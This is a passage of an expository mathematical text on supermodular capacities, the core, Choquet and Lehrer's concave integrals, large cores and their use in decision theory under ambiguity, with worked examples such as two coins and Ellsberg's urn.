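The central theorem, for finitely many states, is that ν is supermodular if and only if its core is non-empty and

∫ f dν = the smallest value of E_p(f) over the core, for every payoff function f.

Suppose first that ν is supermodular. We show that every marginal vector lies in the core. Let ω₁, …, ωₙ be any ordering of the states, let Aᵢ be the set of the first i states, and let p be the marginal vector given by p(ωᵢ) = ν(Aᵢ) − ν(Aᵢ₋₁). We build up any event B by adding its states in the same order. When we add ωᵢ, the part of B already built is contained in Aᵢ₋₁. By increasing marginal weight, ωᵢ adds no more to that part than it adds to Aᵢ₋₁, which is p(ωᵢ). Summing over the states of B gives ν(B) ≤ p(B). This holds for every event B, so p is in the core.

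For example, in S(0.2, 0.5) with the order 1, 2, 3, state 3 gets 0.5, the amount it adds to {1, 2}, whereas it would add only 0.3 to {1}. The marginal vector therefore gives {1, 3} a probability of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, which is above the required 0.5.

The Choquet integral of any payoff function f is its expected value under the marginal vector obtained by ranking the states from the highest payoff to the lowest. We now know that this vector is in the core. Since the integral never exceeds the expected value of f under any measure in the core, it is the smallest of these expected values, which is the lower expectation of f.

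For the converse, suppose that the integral equals the lower expectation for every f. For any events A and B,

1_A + 1_B = 1_{A∪B} + 1_{A∩B},

because a state in both events counts twice on each side and a state in only one of them counts once. The two functions on the right are comonotonic, since A∩B lies inside A∪B, so the integral of the sum is ν(A∪B) + ν(A∩B). By assumption, this is also the smallest value of p(A) + p(B) over the core. Every p in the core has p(A) ≥ ν(A) and p(B) ≥ ν(B), so the smallest value is at least ν(A) + ν(B), which proves that ν is supermodular.

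The proof of the converse uses only functions of the form 1_A + 1_B, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. So if the integral and the lower expectation agree for all payoffs with values 0, 1 and 2, they agree for all payoffs. Exactness requires agreement only for payoffs with values 0 and 1.

The two coins show that exactness is not enough for the core to give back the Choquet integral. For the number of heads, f = (2, 1, 1, 0), the integral is 1/2, but every measure in the core gives an expected value of 1. The integral is the expected value of f under the marginal vector for the order 1, 2, 3, 4, which is (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2). This measure gives the second coin, which is fair, no chance of landing heads, so it is outside the core.

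A corollary is that the integral of a supermodular capacity is superadditive, meaning that

∫ (f + g) dν ≥ ∫ f dν + ∫ g dν,

because a single measure has to minimise the expected value of f + g, while f and g can each have their own. Choquet had already proved that this inequality holds for all f and g exactly when ν is supermodular. As a property of choices, it is a taste for hedging. Since doubling the payoffs doubles the integral, superadditivity also makes the integral a concave function of the payoffs. Marinacci and Montrucchio point out the awkward consequence that "convex" capacities are the ones with concave integrals, and suggest the word "supermodular" to avoid confusion.

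Several people proved parts of the theorem, often in different fields. According to Grabisch, the earliest version is from 1967, when Dempster showed that the marginal vectors of a belief function are corners of its core. Shapley proved in 1971 that the marginal vectors of any supermodular game are the corners of its core. Jack Edmonds proved the same result in combinatorial optimisation at about the same time, and in 1981 Tatsuro Ichiishi proved that a game whose marginal vectors all lie in the core must be supermodular. Marinacci and Montrucchio credit Schmeidler with the equation between the integral and the lower expectation, and Anja De Waegenaere and Peter Wakker with the version for finite games that may take negative values. Marinacci and Montrucchio also cite Freddy Delbaen for related conditions, including one about chains of events.

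### The corners of the core

For any capacity, supermodular or not, the core lies inside the convex hull of the marginal vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Game theorists call this hull the Weber set. Suppose some q in the core were outside the hull. By the separating hyperplane theorem, some payoff function f would then have a smaller expected value under q than under every marginal vector. But the expected value of f under q is at least ∫ f dν, which is the expected value of f under one of the marginal vectors.

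If ν is supermodular, the core contains all the marginal vectors and hence their averages, so the core and the Weber set are equal. Conversely, if the two sets are equal, every marginal vector is in the core, so ν is supermodular by the proof above.

The capacity S(0, 0.6) is not supermodular. Its marginal vectors are the six orderings of 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and they are the vertices of a hexagon, the Weber set. Its core is a smaller triangle whose vertices are the orderings of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. For the payoffs (2, 1, 0), the smallest expected value is 0.4 over the Weber set and 0.8 over the core, while the Choquet integral is 0.6. Whenever the core of a capacity is non-empty, the integral lies between the smallest expected values over these two sets.

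A marginal vector p that lies in the core is a corner of it. Suppose p were the midpoint of two other measures q and r in the core. On each set Aᵢ in p's order, q and r are both at least ν(Aᵢ), and their average is ν(Aᵢ), so both equal ν(Aᵢ). The values on these sets determine a measure, so q and r both equal p. To list the corners of a supermodular capacity's core, we therefore compute the marginal vector for each of the n! orders and delete repetitions. Grabisch notes that n! is also an upper limit on the number of corners for other games, but that there is no general formula for finding those corners.

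The elementary inequalities determine how neighbouring corners are related. Suppose that states i and j come one after the other in an order, just after the states of S. Swapping them leaves the probability of every other state unchanged. It moves some probability from j to i, and the amount is

ν(S∪{i, j}) + ν(S) − ν(S∪{i}) − ν(S∪{j}),

which is the slack in the elementary inequality. If the slack is positive, the two corners are joined by an edge of the core. If it is zero, they coincide.

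In S(0.2, 0.5), swapping the first two states of an order moves b − 2a = 0.1 of probability between them, for example from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). Swapping the last two moves 1 + a − 2b = 0.2, for example from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The sides of the hexagon therefore alternate between short and long. In the urn, four of the six slacks are zero, so its six orders produce only two corners.

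### Several bounds at once

If ν is exact, then for each event some measure in the core gives that event a probability equal to its capacity. If ν is supermodular, then for any chain of events, each contained in the next, a single measure in the core does this for every event in the chain. To find such a measure, we order the states so that each event in the chain is an initial segment of the order, and take the corresponding marginal vector.

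Chains of two events are already enough to characterise supermodularity. For any A and B, suppose that some p in the core agrees with ν on both A∩B and A∪B. Then

ν(A∪B) + ν(A∩B) = p(A∪B) + p(A∩B) = p(A) + p(B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B).

By reversing the same argument, we can show that if ν is supermodular and a measure in its core equals ν on A and on B, it also equals ν on their union and their intersection. In a supermodular game, if a division in the core gives two coalitions only what each could secure alone, then the group of players they share and the two coalitions combined also get only what they could secure alone.

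We saw earlier that a capacity is supermodular exactly when its restriction to every event is exact. Marinacci and Montrucchio give another equivalent condition, essentially due to John Kelley, that uses coarser descriptions of the states instead of smaller events. Suppose we group the states into blocks and assign the blocks probabilities that respect ν's bound on every union of blocks. If ν is supermodular, we can always divide each block's probability among its states so that the result is in the core. Conversely, if ν is balanced and we can do this for every grouping and every such assignment, then ν is supermodular.

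The two coins fail this condition. Suppose we record only the number of heads, so that the blocks are {1} for two heads, {2, 3} for one head and {4} for none. This loses the information that each coin is fair, and the only nontrivial bounds left are that two heads and no heads each have probability at most 1/2. Giving probability 0 to two heads and 1/2 to each of the other results satisfies those bounds, but it makes the expected number of heads 1/2, whereas every joint distribution of two fair coins makes it 1. The Choquet integral of the number of heads is also 1/2, because it depends only on the capacity of unions of these blocks.

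### Which sets of measures a Choquet integral can represent

Suppose we begin with a set of probability measures instead of a capacity. Three advisers assign the probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) to three states. The set consists of all weighted averages of these three measures, so it is a triangle. Each state has a smallest probability of 0.2 and a largest of 0.5, so each pair of states has a smallest probability of 0.5. The lower envelope is therefore S(0.2, 0.5), which is supermodular.

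But the core of S(0.2, 0.5) is the hexagon whose corners are the six orderings of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the advisers supply only three of them. For the payoffs (0, 1, 2), the advisers' measures give expected values of 1.3, 0.8 and 0.9, so the lower expectation over the triangle is 0.8. Over the hexagon it is 0.7, attained at the missing corner (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and this equals the Choquet integral. For (2, 1, 0), the triangle and the hexagon both give 0.7, because the first adviser's measure is the marginal vector for that ranking.

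No other capacity would do better, because the Choquet integral of a bet on an event is the event's capacity. Only S(0.2, 0.5) could therefore give every bet on an event its correct lower expectation, so the triangle's lower expectation is not a Choquet integral. Supermodularity guarantees that the integral equals the lower expectation over the core, but if the information started out as some other set of measures, the core may be larger than that set.

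Let P be a closed convex set of probability measures whose lower expectation is the Choquet integral for some capacity ν. Then ν is the lower envelope of P, so P is contained in the core of ν. The lower expectation over the core is therefore at most the one over P, which equals the Choquet integral, and it can't be below that integral, so all three are equal. By the central theorem, ν is supermodular. P must also be the whole core, because two closed convex sets with the same lower expectations are identical. The closed convex sets whose lower expectations are Choquet integrals are therefore exactly the cores of supermodular capacities.

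We can recognise these sets by the directions of their edges. *Core-based criterion for extreme supermodular functions* proves that the cores of supermodular games are the generalized permutohedra, a class of polytopes that Alexander Postnikov introduced. The corners of an ordinary permutohedron are all the orderings of a list of different numbers, like those of the hexagon of S(0.2, 0.5). Moving the corners without changing the directions of the edges gives a generalized permutohedron, though some edges may shrink to length zero. Along each edge, probability moves between only two states.

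The advisers' triangle fails this test, because going from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) changes all three probabilities. The core of S(0, 1/2) is also a triangle, but it passes, because going from (0, 1/2, 1/2) to (1/2, 0, 1/2) only moves probability from state 2 to state 1. In the triangle diagram for three states, a polygon passes if each of its sides is parallel to a side of the diagram. A disc of any size fails because it has no straight sides.

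With four states, even a core can fail to be a generalized permutohedron. The core of the two coins is a segment from (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2) to (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0). All four probabilities change along it, whereas only two change along any edge of a generalized permutohedron. *Core-based criterion for extreme supermodular functions* warns that some papers on permutohedra can be misread as saying that a polytope is a generalized permutohedron whenever its bounds on events are all attained, which is only exactness.

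Suppose that we know only a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state, and that the bounds are consistent. The resulting set of probability measures always passes the test, because along any of its edges all but two of the states are fixed at one of their bounds, so probability can only move between the remaining two. Bounds on single states therefore never cause a mismatch between the core and the integral. A mismatch requires information about combinations of states, such as the fairness of two overlapping coins or, as with the advisers, correlations between opinions.

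### Building blocks

If ν is a weighted average of two supermodular capacities, its marginal vectors are the same weighted averages of theirs. Its core then consists of all the averages of one measure from each core. For instance,

S(0, 0.4) = 0.8 × S(0, 1/2) + 0.2 × S(0, 0).

The core of S(0, 1/2) is a triangle. The core of S(0, 0) is the set of all probability measures, which is a triangle pointing the other way. Averaging points of the two triangles with fixed weights gives the hexagonal core of S(0, 0.4).

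Some supermodular games cannot be broken up into simpler ones. To set additive games aside, we subtract from the value of each event the values of the single states in it, so that every single state gets 0. A supermodular game normalized in this way is extreme if it can be written as a sum of two such games only when both are multiples of it. Grabisch reports that Shapley found all 37 extreme types for four states, but there is no general description for more states.

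*Core-based criterion for extreme supermodular functions* supplies a test for any given game. Write the corners of the core as the rows of a table with one column per state, and look for other tables of the same size that satisfy two conditions:

- wherever the original table has a 0, the new one has a 0 too;
- if two corners both give an event its smallest possible value, the two new rows give that event equal totals.

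The game is extreme exactly when the only solutions are multiples of the original table. All the conditions are linear equations.

For S(0, 1/2), the rows are (0, 1/2, 1/2), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2, 0), and we keep the zeros. The first two rows both give {1, 2} its smallest value, so the second entry of row one must equal the first entry of row two. The other two pairs give similar equations. The rows must also have equal totals, because every corner gives Ω the same value. These equations make all six remaining entries equal, so S(0, 1/2) is extreme. S(0, 0.4), whose corners are the orderings of 0, 0.4 and 0.6, is not extreme. Replacing every 0.4 by 0 and every 0.6 by 1 gives a solution that isn't a multiple of the original.

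Geometrically, a supermodular game is extreme when the pattern of which corners of the core reach which bounds fixes the core's shape, leaving only its size free. We can change the relative lengths of a hexagon's sides without changing this pattern, but the triangle of S(0, 1/2) can only grow or shrink.

Averaging the cores of supermodular capacities gives the core of their average, but this need not hold for exact capacities that are not supermodular. One of the paper's examples, rescaled to a capacity, assigns 1/2 to every triple of four states, 1/4 to every pair except {3, 4}, and 0 to {3, 4} and to single states. It is an extreme supermodular capacity, but it is also the average of two exact capacities that are not supermodular. Their cores have 3 and 4 corners, so the averages of one measure from each can form a polytope with at most 12 corners, while the core of the average has 13.

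### Sorting instead of linear programming

Minimising an expected value over a core normally means solving a linear programme with a constraint for every event. If the capacity is supermodular, we only need to sort the states by payoff and compute one marginal vector, which requires evaluating the capacity once per state.

This is Edmonds's greedy method from optimisation. It starts with the state that has the highest payoff and gives it as little probability as its own lower bound allows. It then gives the next state as little as the bound on the first two allows, and continues this way without revising earlier choices. Supermodularity ensures that these choices never break the bound on any other event. In the two-coin example, however, the method gives state 1 probability 0, state 2 probability 1/2 and state 3 probability 0, which breaks the bound on {1, 3}.

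Edmonds worked with upper bounds and with submodularity, which reverses the supermodular inequality. Grabisch explains that the base polyhedron, which Edmonds studied, is the core of the conjugate, so methods from optimisation apply directly to beliefs.

Algorithms can maximise a supermodular function over all 2ⁿ events in time that grows only like a fixed power of n, provided that we can look up or compute the function's value at any event. This gives a quick way to check whether a measure p is in the core of a supermodular capacity ν. The function ν(A) − p(A) is supermodular, because subtracting an additive function preserves the supermodular inequality, and p is in the core exactly when the maximum of this function is 0.

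### The most even measure in the core

Minimising or maximising an expected value always leads to a corner of the core. Some applications need a point further inside. The entropy of a probability measure,

−Σ p(ω) log p(ω),

is larger the more evenly the measure spreads its probability, and its maximum over the core serves as a measure of a person's total uncertainty. Researchers in machine learning use this maximum to build decision trees and to judge how uncertain a prediction is.

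Joaquín Abellán and Serafín Moral published an exact method for supermodular capacities in 2006. It finds the event A with the highest average weight per state, ν(A)/|A|, taking the largest such event if there are several, and gives each of its states that average. It then removes those states, replaces the capacity of each remaining event B with ν(A∪B) − ν(A), and repeats. If the urn of 90 balls had 18 red balls, the capacity of "black or yellow" would be 0.8, an average of 0.4 per colour, compared with 1/3 for the three colours together and 0.2 for red alone. Black and yellow would therefore get 0.4 each, and red would get the remaining 0.2.

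*Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities* (Vu, Destercke and Pichon, 2026) shows that a number of maximisations proportional to n is enough to find the best event, even though there are exponentially many events to compare and Abellán and Moral called the problem difficult. The average isn't supermodular, but ν(A) − λ|A| is, for any fixed number λ. If its maximum is positive, some event has an average above λ, and we can raise λ and try again. With this search, the old method needs on the order of n² maximisations in all. A different method, which repeatedly splits the set of states in two, needs only on the order of n.

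Even so, general algorithms for maximising supermodular functions are slow. Vu and colleagues cite one whose running time grows like n⁶, even if looking up a capacity takes no time, so for large problems they recommend an approximation that relies on sorting. It starts from a measure in the core and replaces the entropy with its best linear approximation at that point. It then uses the greedy method to find the corner of the core that maximises this linear function, moves part of the way towards that corner, and repeats from the new point. Because entropy is concave, each step also gives an upper limit on how far the current value is from the maximum.

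They tried this on capacities of the form φ(p(A)), with three different convex functions φ. For 20,000 states, the steps took at most about 0.2 seconds on a laptop to come within 0.1 per cent of the maximum, but finding a starting point with no zero probabilities took 4 to 6 seconds. A slight change to the entropy formula removes the need for such a starting point, and they then handled 500,000 states in about 4 to 6 seconds. A capacity on that many states has 2 to the power 500,000 values, so this is only possible because a formula supplies the few that the method needs.

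When the only information is a lower and an upper bound on each state's probability, the answer gives every state the same probability x if its bounds allow it, and otherwise whichever bound is nearer to x. The total probability rises with x, so a search quickly finds a value of x at which the total equals 1. For 10 million states, Vu and colleagues' method took about 0.3 seconds, while an earlier method of Abellán and Moral took between 13 and 25 seconds, depending on how wide the bounds were.

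## Other integrals for capacities that are not supermodular

If a capacity has a core but is not supermodular, the Choquet integral of some payoff functions is lower than their expected value under every measure in the core. With the two coins, the expected number of heads is 1, but the Choquet integral is 1/2. This is because the integral splits the payoffs (2, 1, 1, 0) into a bet on at least one head and a bet on two heads, which have capacities 1/2 and 0. The same payoffs are the sum of a bet on heads for the first coin and a bet on heads for the second, and these have capacity 1/2 each, which adds up to 1.

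Two other integrals use overlapping events like these. One is the lower expectation over the core. The other is the concave integral, proposed by Ehud Lehrer, a game theorist at Tel Aviv University.

### The lower expectation as an integral

Walley's term "natural extension" covers the lower expectation of any payoff function, not just the envelope ν₊ on events. The duality argument behind Schmeidler's criterion works for a payoff function f just as it does for a bet on one event. If the core is non-empty,

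min E_p(f) over the core = max { Σ λ(A) ν(A) − λ₀ : λ ≥ 0, λ₀ ≥ 0, Σ λ(A) 1_A − λ₀ ≤ f }.

As with bets on events, if a bundle of tickets never pays more than f plus λ₀, then f is worth at least the price of the bundle minus λ₀. For the payoffs (2, 1, 0) under S(0, 0.6), a bundle could contain two tickets on {1, 2} and one on {1, 3}. It pays (3, 2, 1), which is f plus 1 in each state. The bundle costs 1.8, so f is worth at least 0.8, and this is exactly the expected value of f under the measure (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which is in the core.

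The natural extension is the most cautious coherent way to price all payoff functions, given the prices of bets on events. As Miranda explains in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, other coherent extensions may exist, but they involve stronger judgements than the given prices imply. For example, the three advisers' lower expectation of (0, 1, 2) in the previous section was higher than the lower expectation over the core.

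On three states, every exact capacity is supermodular, so the lower expectation is still a Choquet integral, but with respect to the envelope ν₊ instead of ν. For S(0, 0.6) the envelope is S(0.2, 0.6), so the lower expectation of (2, 1, 0) is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. With four states, replacing ν with ν₊ can fail to give the lower expectation. For example, the capacity of the two coins is already exact, so it equals its envelope.

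Unlike the Choquet integral, the lower expectation is not comonotonically additive. For example, the values it gives to the bets on at least one head and on two heads do not add up to the value it gives to the number of heads. *Exact functionals and their core* (2003) implies that a monotone, superadditive and homogeneous rule that respects sure payoffs is a Choquet integral if it is also comonotonically additive, so this loss of additivity is unavoidable.

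The lower expectation also needs a non-empty core. Under S(0, 5/6), t tickets on each pair cost 2.5t and pay 2t in every state. Subtracting 2t leaves a payoff of 0 with a supposed value of t/2, which can be arbitrarily large. The dual formula therefore gives every payoff function an infinite value. Miranda takes this as a reason to check for sure losses before working out what the prices imply.

*Weakly Consistent Extensions of Lower Previsions* (2018) still finds a use for the Choquet integral when the capacity is not supermodular, although the integral is then generally not coherent. Compared with an extension based on a weaker requirement, 2-coherence, the Choquet integral is easier to compute, gives tighter values and keeps comonotonic additivity.

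### Lehrer's concave integral

For a payoff function f ≥ 0, the concave integral is

max { Σ λ(A) ν(A) : λ ≥ 0, Σ λ(A) 1_A = f }.

The concave integral of f is the highest total value we can get by splitting f into bets on events. The Choquet integral uses one such split, into nested events, so it never exceeds the concave integral.

The dual linear programme is the one from the proof of the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, with f(ω) as the price of each unit given to state ω:

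minimise Σ f(ω) x(ω) subject to x(A) ≥ ν(A) for every non-empty event A.

The concave integral is therefore the smallest integral of f with respect to any additive function that dominates ν, whatever that function's total. The core contains only the functions with total 1, so the concave integral never exceeds the lower expectation. For (2, 1, 0) under S(0, 0.6), the minimising function is (0, 0.6, 0.6), which has total 1.2 and gives an integral of 0.6. For the two coins, the concave integral of the number of heads is 1, because the values of the bets on each coin already add up to 1.

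In *Sandwich games*, Lehrer and Teper (2015) interpret ν(A) as what a team A of workers produces per unit of time. If f(ω) is the number of hours worker ω has available, the concave integral is the most that the workers can produce. In S(0, 0.6), a worker produces nothing alone and any pair produces 0.6 an hour. If workers 1, 2 and 3 have two hours, one hour and none, workers 1 and 2 can work together for one hour, after which worker 1 has nobody to work with.

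Lehrer (2005), in *A New Integral for Capacities*, characterises the integral by conditions that relate different capacities to each other. Here a capacity can have any total, so every non-negative additive function counts as one. One set of conditions is as follows:

- For an additive capacity, the integral is the ordinary one.
- A weighted average of two payoff functions is worth at least the same average of their values.
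- Multiplying the payoffs by a non-negative number multiplies the integral by that number.
- If one capacity gives every event at least as much as another does, its integral is at least as large for every payoff function.
- A bet on A is worth at least ν(A).

These conditions leave only one possible integral. If an additive function x dominates ν, the integral of f with respect to ν is at most its integral with respect to x, Σ f(ω) x(ω). So the integral is at most the minimum of this sum over all dominating x. If we split f into bets on events, concavity and homogeneity make f worth at least the sum of the bets' values, so the integral is at least the maximum total value over all splits. By duality, the two bounds are equal.

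The Choquet integral is concave only if ν is supermodular. The lower expectation is concave, but it can fall when the capacity rises. If S(0, 0.6) had the value 1.2 on Ω instead of 1, its core would include (0, 0.6, 0.6), and the lower expectation of (2, 1, 0) would drop from 0.8 to 0.6.

Lehrer prefers the new integral to Choquet's mainly because it is concave, and concavity can express an aversion to uncertainty. Suppose we pick one of the three pairs of states at random and bet 1 on it. Whichever state occurs, the average payoff is 2/3. Lehrer argues that a guaranteed 2/3 should therefore be worth at least the average value of the three bets. Another advantage is that the definition still works when ν gives the values of only a few events. For example, we could calculate the expected number of heads from the four events about single coins, without working out the capacities of the other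 events.

### Large cores

The concave integral and the lower expectation differ only because of dominating functions whose total is above 1. The two are equal if each of these functions lies above a measure in the core. W. W. Sharkey introduced this condition in 1982. A core that satisfies it is called large, which means that for every additive x that dominates ν, some p in the core has p(ω) ≤ x(ω) in every state ω.

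Azrieli and Lehrer (2007), in *Extendable Cooperative Games*, prove that a capacity with a non-empty core has a large core if and only if its concave integral equals the lower expectation for every f ≥ 0. If the core is large, we can replace any minimising x by a core measure below it without raising the value of f, because f ≥ 0. Conversely, suppose that some additive set function x dominates the capacity but has no core measure below it. The additive functions that lie above some core measure form a closed convex set that excludes x, so a separating hyperplane gives a payoff function f ≥ 0 whose value under x is strictly below its expected value under every core measure.

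In S(0, 0.6) the function (0, 0.6, 0.6) dominates ν, but every measure in the core gives state 1 at least 0.2, so the core is not large. In a game, this means that a larger total can leave a player worse off. If the three players had 1.2 to divide instead of 1, player 1 could get nothing in a division that no coalition can improve on. Problems can also arise when players join one at a time. Players 1 and 2 alone might settle on (0, 0.6), but when player 3 joins, the remaining 0.4 is too little to satisfy the pair {1, 3}, so players 1 and 2 have to renegotiate. Azrieli and Lehrer show that this cannot happen when the core is large.

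Estévez-Fernández (2011), in *New Characterizations for Largeness of the Core*, gives a test that uses only the capacity's values. Take any family of events, other than {Ω}, that covers every state and has no superfluous member. Let g(ω) be the number of times that the family covers ω, minus 1. The core is large if and only if every such family satisfies

Σ ν(A) ≤ 1 + the concave integral of g.

To see why this is enough, let x be a dominating function that we cannot lower in any state, and suppose that its total exceeds 1. Each state then belongs to some event A other than Ω with x(A) = ν(A), since otherwise we could lower x there. Choose a minimal family of these events that covers Ω. Summing the equalities over this family gives Σ ν(A) = x(Ω) + Σ g(ω) x(ω). The last sum is at least the concave integral of g, so the inequality gives x(Ω) ≤ 1, a contradiction. Every minimal dominating function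 is therefore in the core.

For S(a, b), the test reduces to a ≤ 1/3 and 2b ≤ 1 + a. S(0.3, 0.4) passes even though it is not exact, and its concave integral of a bet on {1, 2} is 0.6, while its capacity of {1, 2} is 0.4. A large core does imply exactness if the capacity is totally balanced, because the concave integral of a bet on A is then ν(A). Supermodular capacities have large cores because the concave integral lies between the Choquet integral and the lower expectation, which are equal for these capacities.

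Does exactness imply a large core? Biswas, Parthasarathy and colleagues (1999), in *Large cores and exactness*, proved that it does for three or four players but not for five or more. Lehrer's 2005 draft had given exactness as the condition for the two integrals to agree, which is therefore not quite right. We can construct a counterexample from the type of covering family that Estévez-Fernández identifies. Let ν be the lower envelope of the measures (0, 2/3, 0, 0, 1/3) and (1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 0) on five states. Its bounds on {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 5} are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. For any p in the core, adding them gives

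1 + 2p({1}) + p({2}) ≥ 5/3,

so the payoffs (2, 1, 0, 0, 0) have a lower expectation of 2/3. But the concave integral can only use events inside {1, 2}, since the other states pay nothing. The capacity gives 1/3 to {1, 2} and 0 to each of its states, so the concave integral is 1/3.

These are the values of the three integrals in the examples so far, with two further payoff functions:

| Capacity | Payoffs | Choquet | Concave | Lower expectation |
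|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(0, 0.6) | (2, 1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| S(0, 0.6) | (3, 2, 1) | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| two coins | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| five-state envelope | (2, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| S(0, 5/6) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 5/4 | core is empty |

### Objections to the concave integral

The top two rows of the table show that adding a sure payoff of 1 to (2, 1, 0) raises its concave integral by 1.2. Someone who chose by this integral would prefer a certain 0.7 to (2, 1, 0), but would reverse that preference if both options paid 1 more. The increase of 1.2 makes sense in the production problem, because an extra hour for everyone gives worker 1 a partner for an hour that was previously idle. It is much harder to defend if the payoffs are money or utility with an arbitrary zero point.

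*Integral Representation of Coherent Lower Previsions by Super-Additive Integrals* (2020) gives a similar example with S(0, 1), where the constant 1 is worth 3/2, (2, 1, 0) is worth 1 and their sum is worth 3. That capacity has an empty core, but the problem also occurs with S(0, 0.6), whose core is non-empty. A large core prevents it, because the concave integral then equals the lower expectation.

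If the core is not empty, we can also obtain the lower expectation from the concave integral by adding a constant c to every payoff, taking the integral and subtracting c again. The result never falls as c grows, and it equals the lower expectation once c is large enough. This follows from the dual formula for the lower expectation, in which λ₀ has the role of c. For (2, 1, 0) under S(0, 0.6), c = 1 is enough. The procedure also works for negative payoffs, for which the concave integral itself is not defined.

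Another objection to the concave integral is that it can conflict with stochastic dominance. Under S(0, 0.6), the payoffs (3, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 1) reach every level with the same capacity, so their Choquet integrals are equal, but their concave integrals are 1.8 and 1.6. Lehrer shows that concavity makes such conflicts unavoidable. Under S(0, 1), a bet on any pair of states reaches every level with the same capacity as a certain payoff of 1, so the two should have the same value. But a certain 1 is also half the sum of the bets on the three pairs, so a concave and homogeneous integral must give it at least 3/2 times the value of one bet. Both conditions can hold only if the shared value is zero or negative. This counts against the concave integral only if the capacities of the levels include everything relevant about a payoff function. Under S(0, 0.6) they don't, because the bounds on pairs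 imply that state 1 has a probability of at least 0.2, so an extra payoff there should be worth something.

The three integrals compare as follows:

| | Choquet | Concave | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff functions covered | all | non-negative | all |
| Exists if the core is empty | yes | yes | no |
| Gives every bet on an event its capacity | always | if totally balanced | if exact |
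| A sure payoff adds its own amount | always | with a non-empty core, only if it is large | always |
| Adds over comonotonic functions | always | not in general | not in general |
| Concave in the payoffs | only if supermodular | always | always |
| Method of calculation | sorting | linear programme | linear programme |

When the bounds describe evidence and the core is non-empty, the lower expectation is the better choice because it yields exactly the conclusions that the bounds support. The concave integral suits production problems and games, where zero has a fixed meaning and a team's output does not depend on what other teams could do.

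### Restricting the splits

Later work treats the choice of integral as a choice of which splits to allow. In *Decomposition-integral* (2014), Yaarit Even and Lehrer fix a list of permitted collections of events and take the highest total value among the splits that use one of them. Allowing every collection gives the concave integral, and allowing only nested ones gives the Choquet integral. *Decomposition approaches to integration without a measure* (2015) also considers covers, which are sets of bets that together pay at least as much as the given payoffs in every state. Taking the lowest total value among the covers leads to a convex integral. For example, under S(0.4, 1), the conjugate of S(0, 0.6), the lowest-value cover of (2, 1, 0) is two bets on state 1 and one on state 2. Its total value is 1.2, which is also the largest expected value of (2, 1, 0) over the core of S(0, 0.6).

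If the permitted events are disjoint, the integral multiplies each event's capacity by its lowest payoff and adds the results. *Integral Representation of Coherent Lower Previsions by Super-Additive Integrals* shows that we can then make the integral coherent by extending it to negative payoffs and dividing by the value of a sure payoff of 1. In the urn, the permitted events could be red and "black or yellow", whose probabilities we know. The payoffs (2, 1, 0) are then worth 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0 = 2/3, their lower expectation. *A Discrete Choquet Integral for Ordered Systems* (2011) treats the more general case where a person knows the probabilities of all events in an algebra, a family closed under unions and complements. It shows that Lehrer's integral is then a form of Choquet integral, which a greedy algorithm can compute.

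Lehrer and Teper ask when a concave extension is possible if all payoffs must stay between 0 and 1. In the production problem, this amounts to asking whether teams working one at a time can achieve the best output within the hours of the worker who has the most. In S(0, 5/6), with one hour per worker, the best plan has each pair work for half an hour. The pairs need an hour and a half if they work one at a time, so the answer is no. The answer is always yes for supermodular capacities and for totally balanced capacities on three states.

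## What the conditions mean for choice under ambiguity

Ellsberg's urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probability measure fits both choices. The first requires red to be more probable than black. Yellow is in both events of the second choice, so that choice requires black to be more probable than red. Decision theorists call a situation with unknown probabilities ambiguous, and a dislike of such situations ambiguity aversion. Two theories from 1989 account for the choices, one with a capacity and the other with a set of measures.

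### Two theories and one weakened axiom

Both theories use a setting devised by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann. An act assigns a lottery with known chances to each state. A utility function gives each lottery an expected utility, so an act becomes a payoff function measured in utility. In each state, the mixture αf + (1 − α)g of two acts gives the lottery of f with chance α and the lottery of g otherwise, so its expected utility is the weighted average of theirs.

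In Schmeidler's (1989) theory of Choquet expected utility, a person ranks acts by the Choquet integral of their utilities. In maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed the same year, a person ranks acts by their smallest expected utility over a closed convex set C of probability measures.

The theories share most of their axioms with ordinary expected utility. Preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy a continuity condition, and an act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. The theories differ from expected utility, and from each other, on the independence axiom, which requires that if f is better than g, then mixing both with a third act h in the same proportions does not change the ranking.

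The independence axiom is hard to accept in the urn example. Bets on black and on yellow seem equally good. Suppose we mix each of them, half and half, with a bet on yellow. The bet on yellow is unchanged, but the bet on black becomes a coin toss for the prize whenever the ball is not red, so it wins with a known chance of 1/3. Independence requires indifference between the two resulting bets, although only the bet on yellow is still ambiguous.

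Schmeidler therefore required independence only when f, g and h are comonotonic, so that none of them can hedge another. Gilboa and Schmeidler required it only when h is constant. They added the axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which, if f and g are equally good, no mixture of them is worse than either.

The theories give the same values for Ellsberg's bets. With the urn's capacity, a bet that pays 1 has a Choquet integral of 1/3 on red, 0 on black, 2/3 on "black or yellow" and 1/3 on "red or yellow". These are also the smallest expected utilities if C is the set of all probability measures (1/3, t, 2/3 − t).

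The choices do not require such extreme caution. If t runs only from 1/4 to 5/12, a bet on black is worth 1/4 and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth 7/12, so both preferences still hold. Gilboa and Marinacci point out that C need not contain every measure the evidence allows, in answer to the common complaint that judging every act by its worst case is almost paranoid. The axioms concern only choices, so C reflects both information and taste, and a bold person with poor information may have a small C.

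### Where the theories coincide

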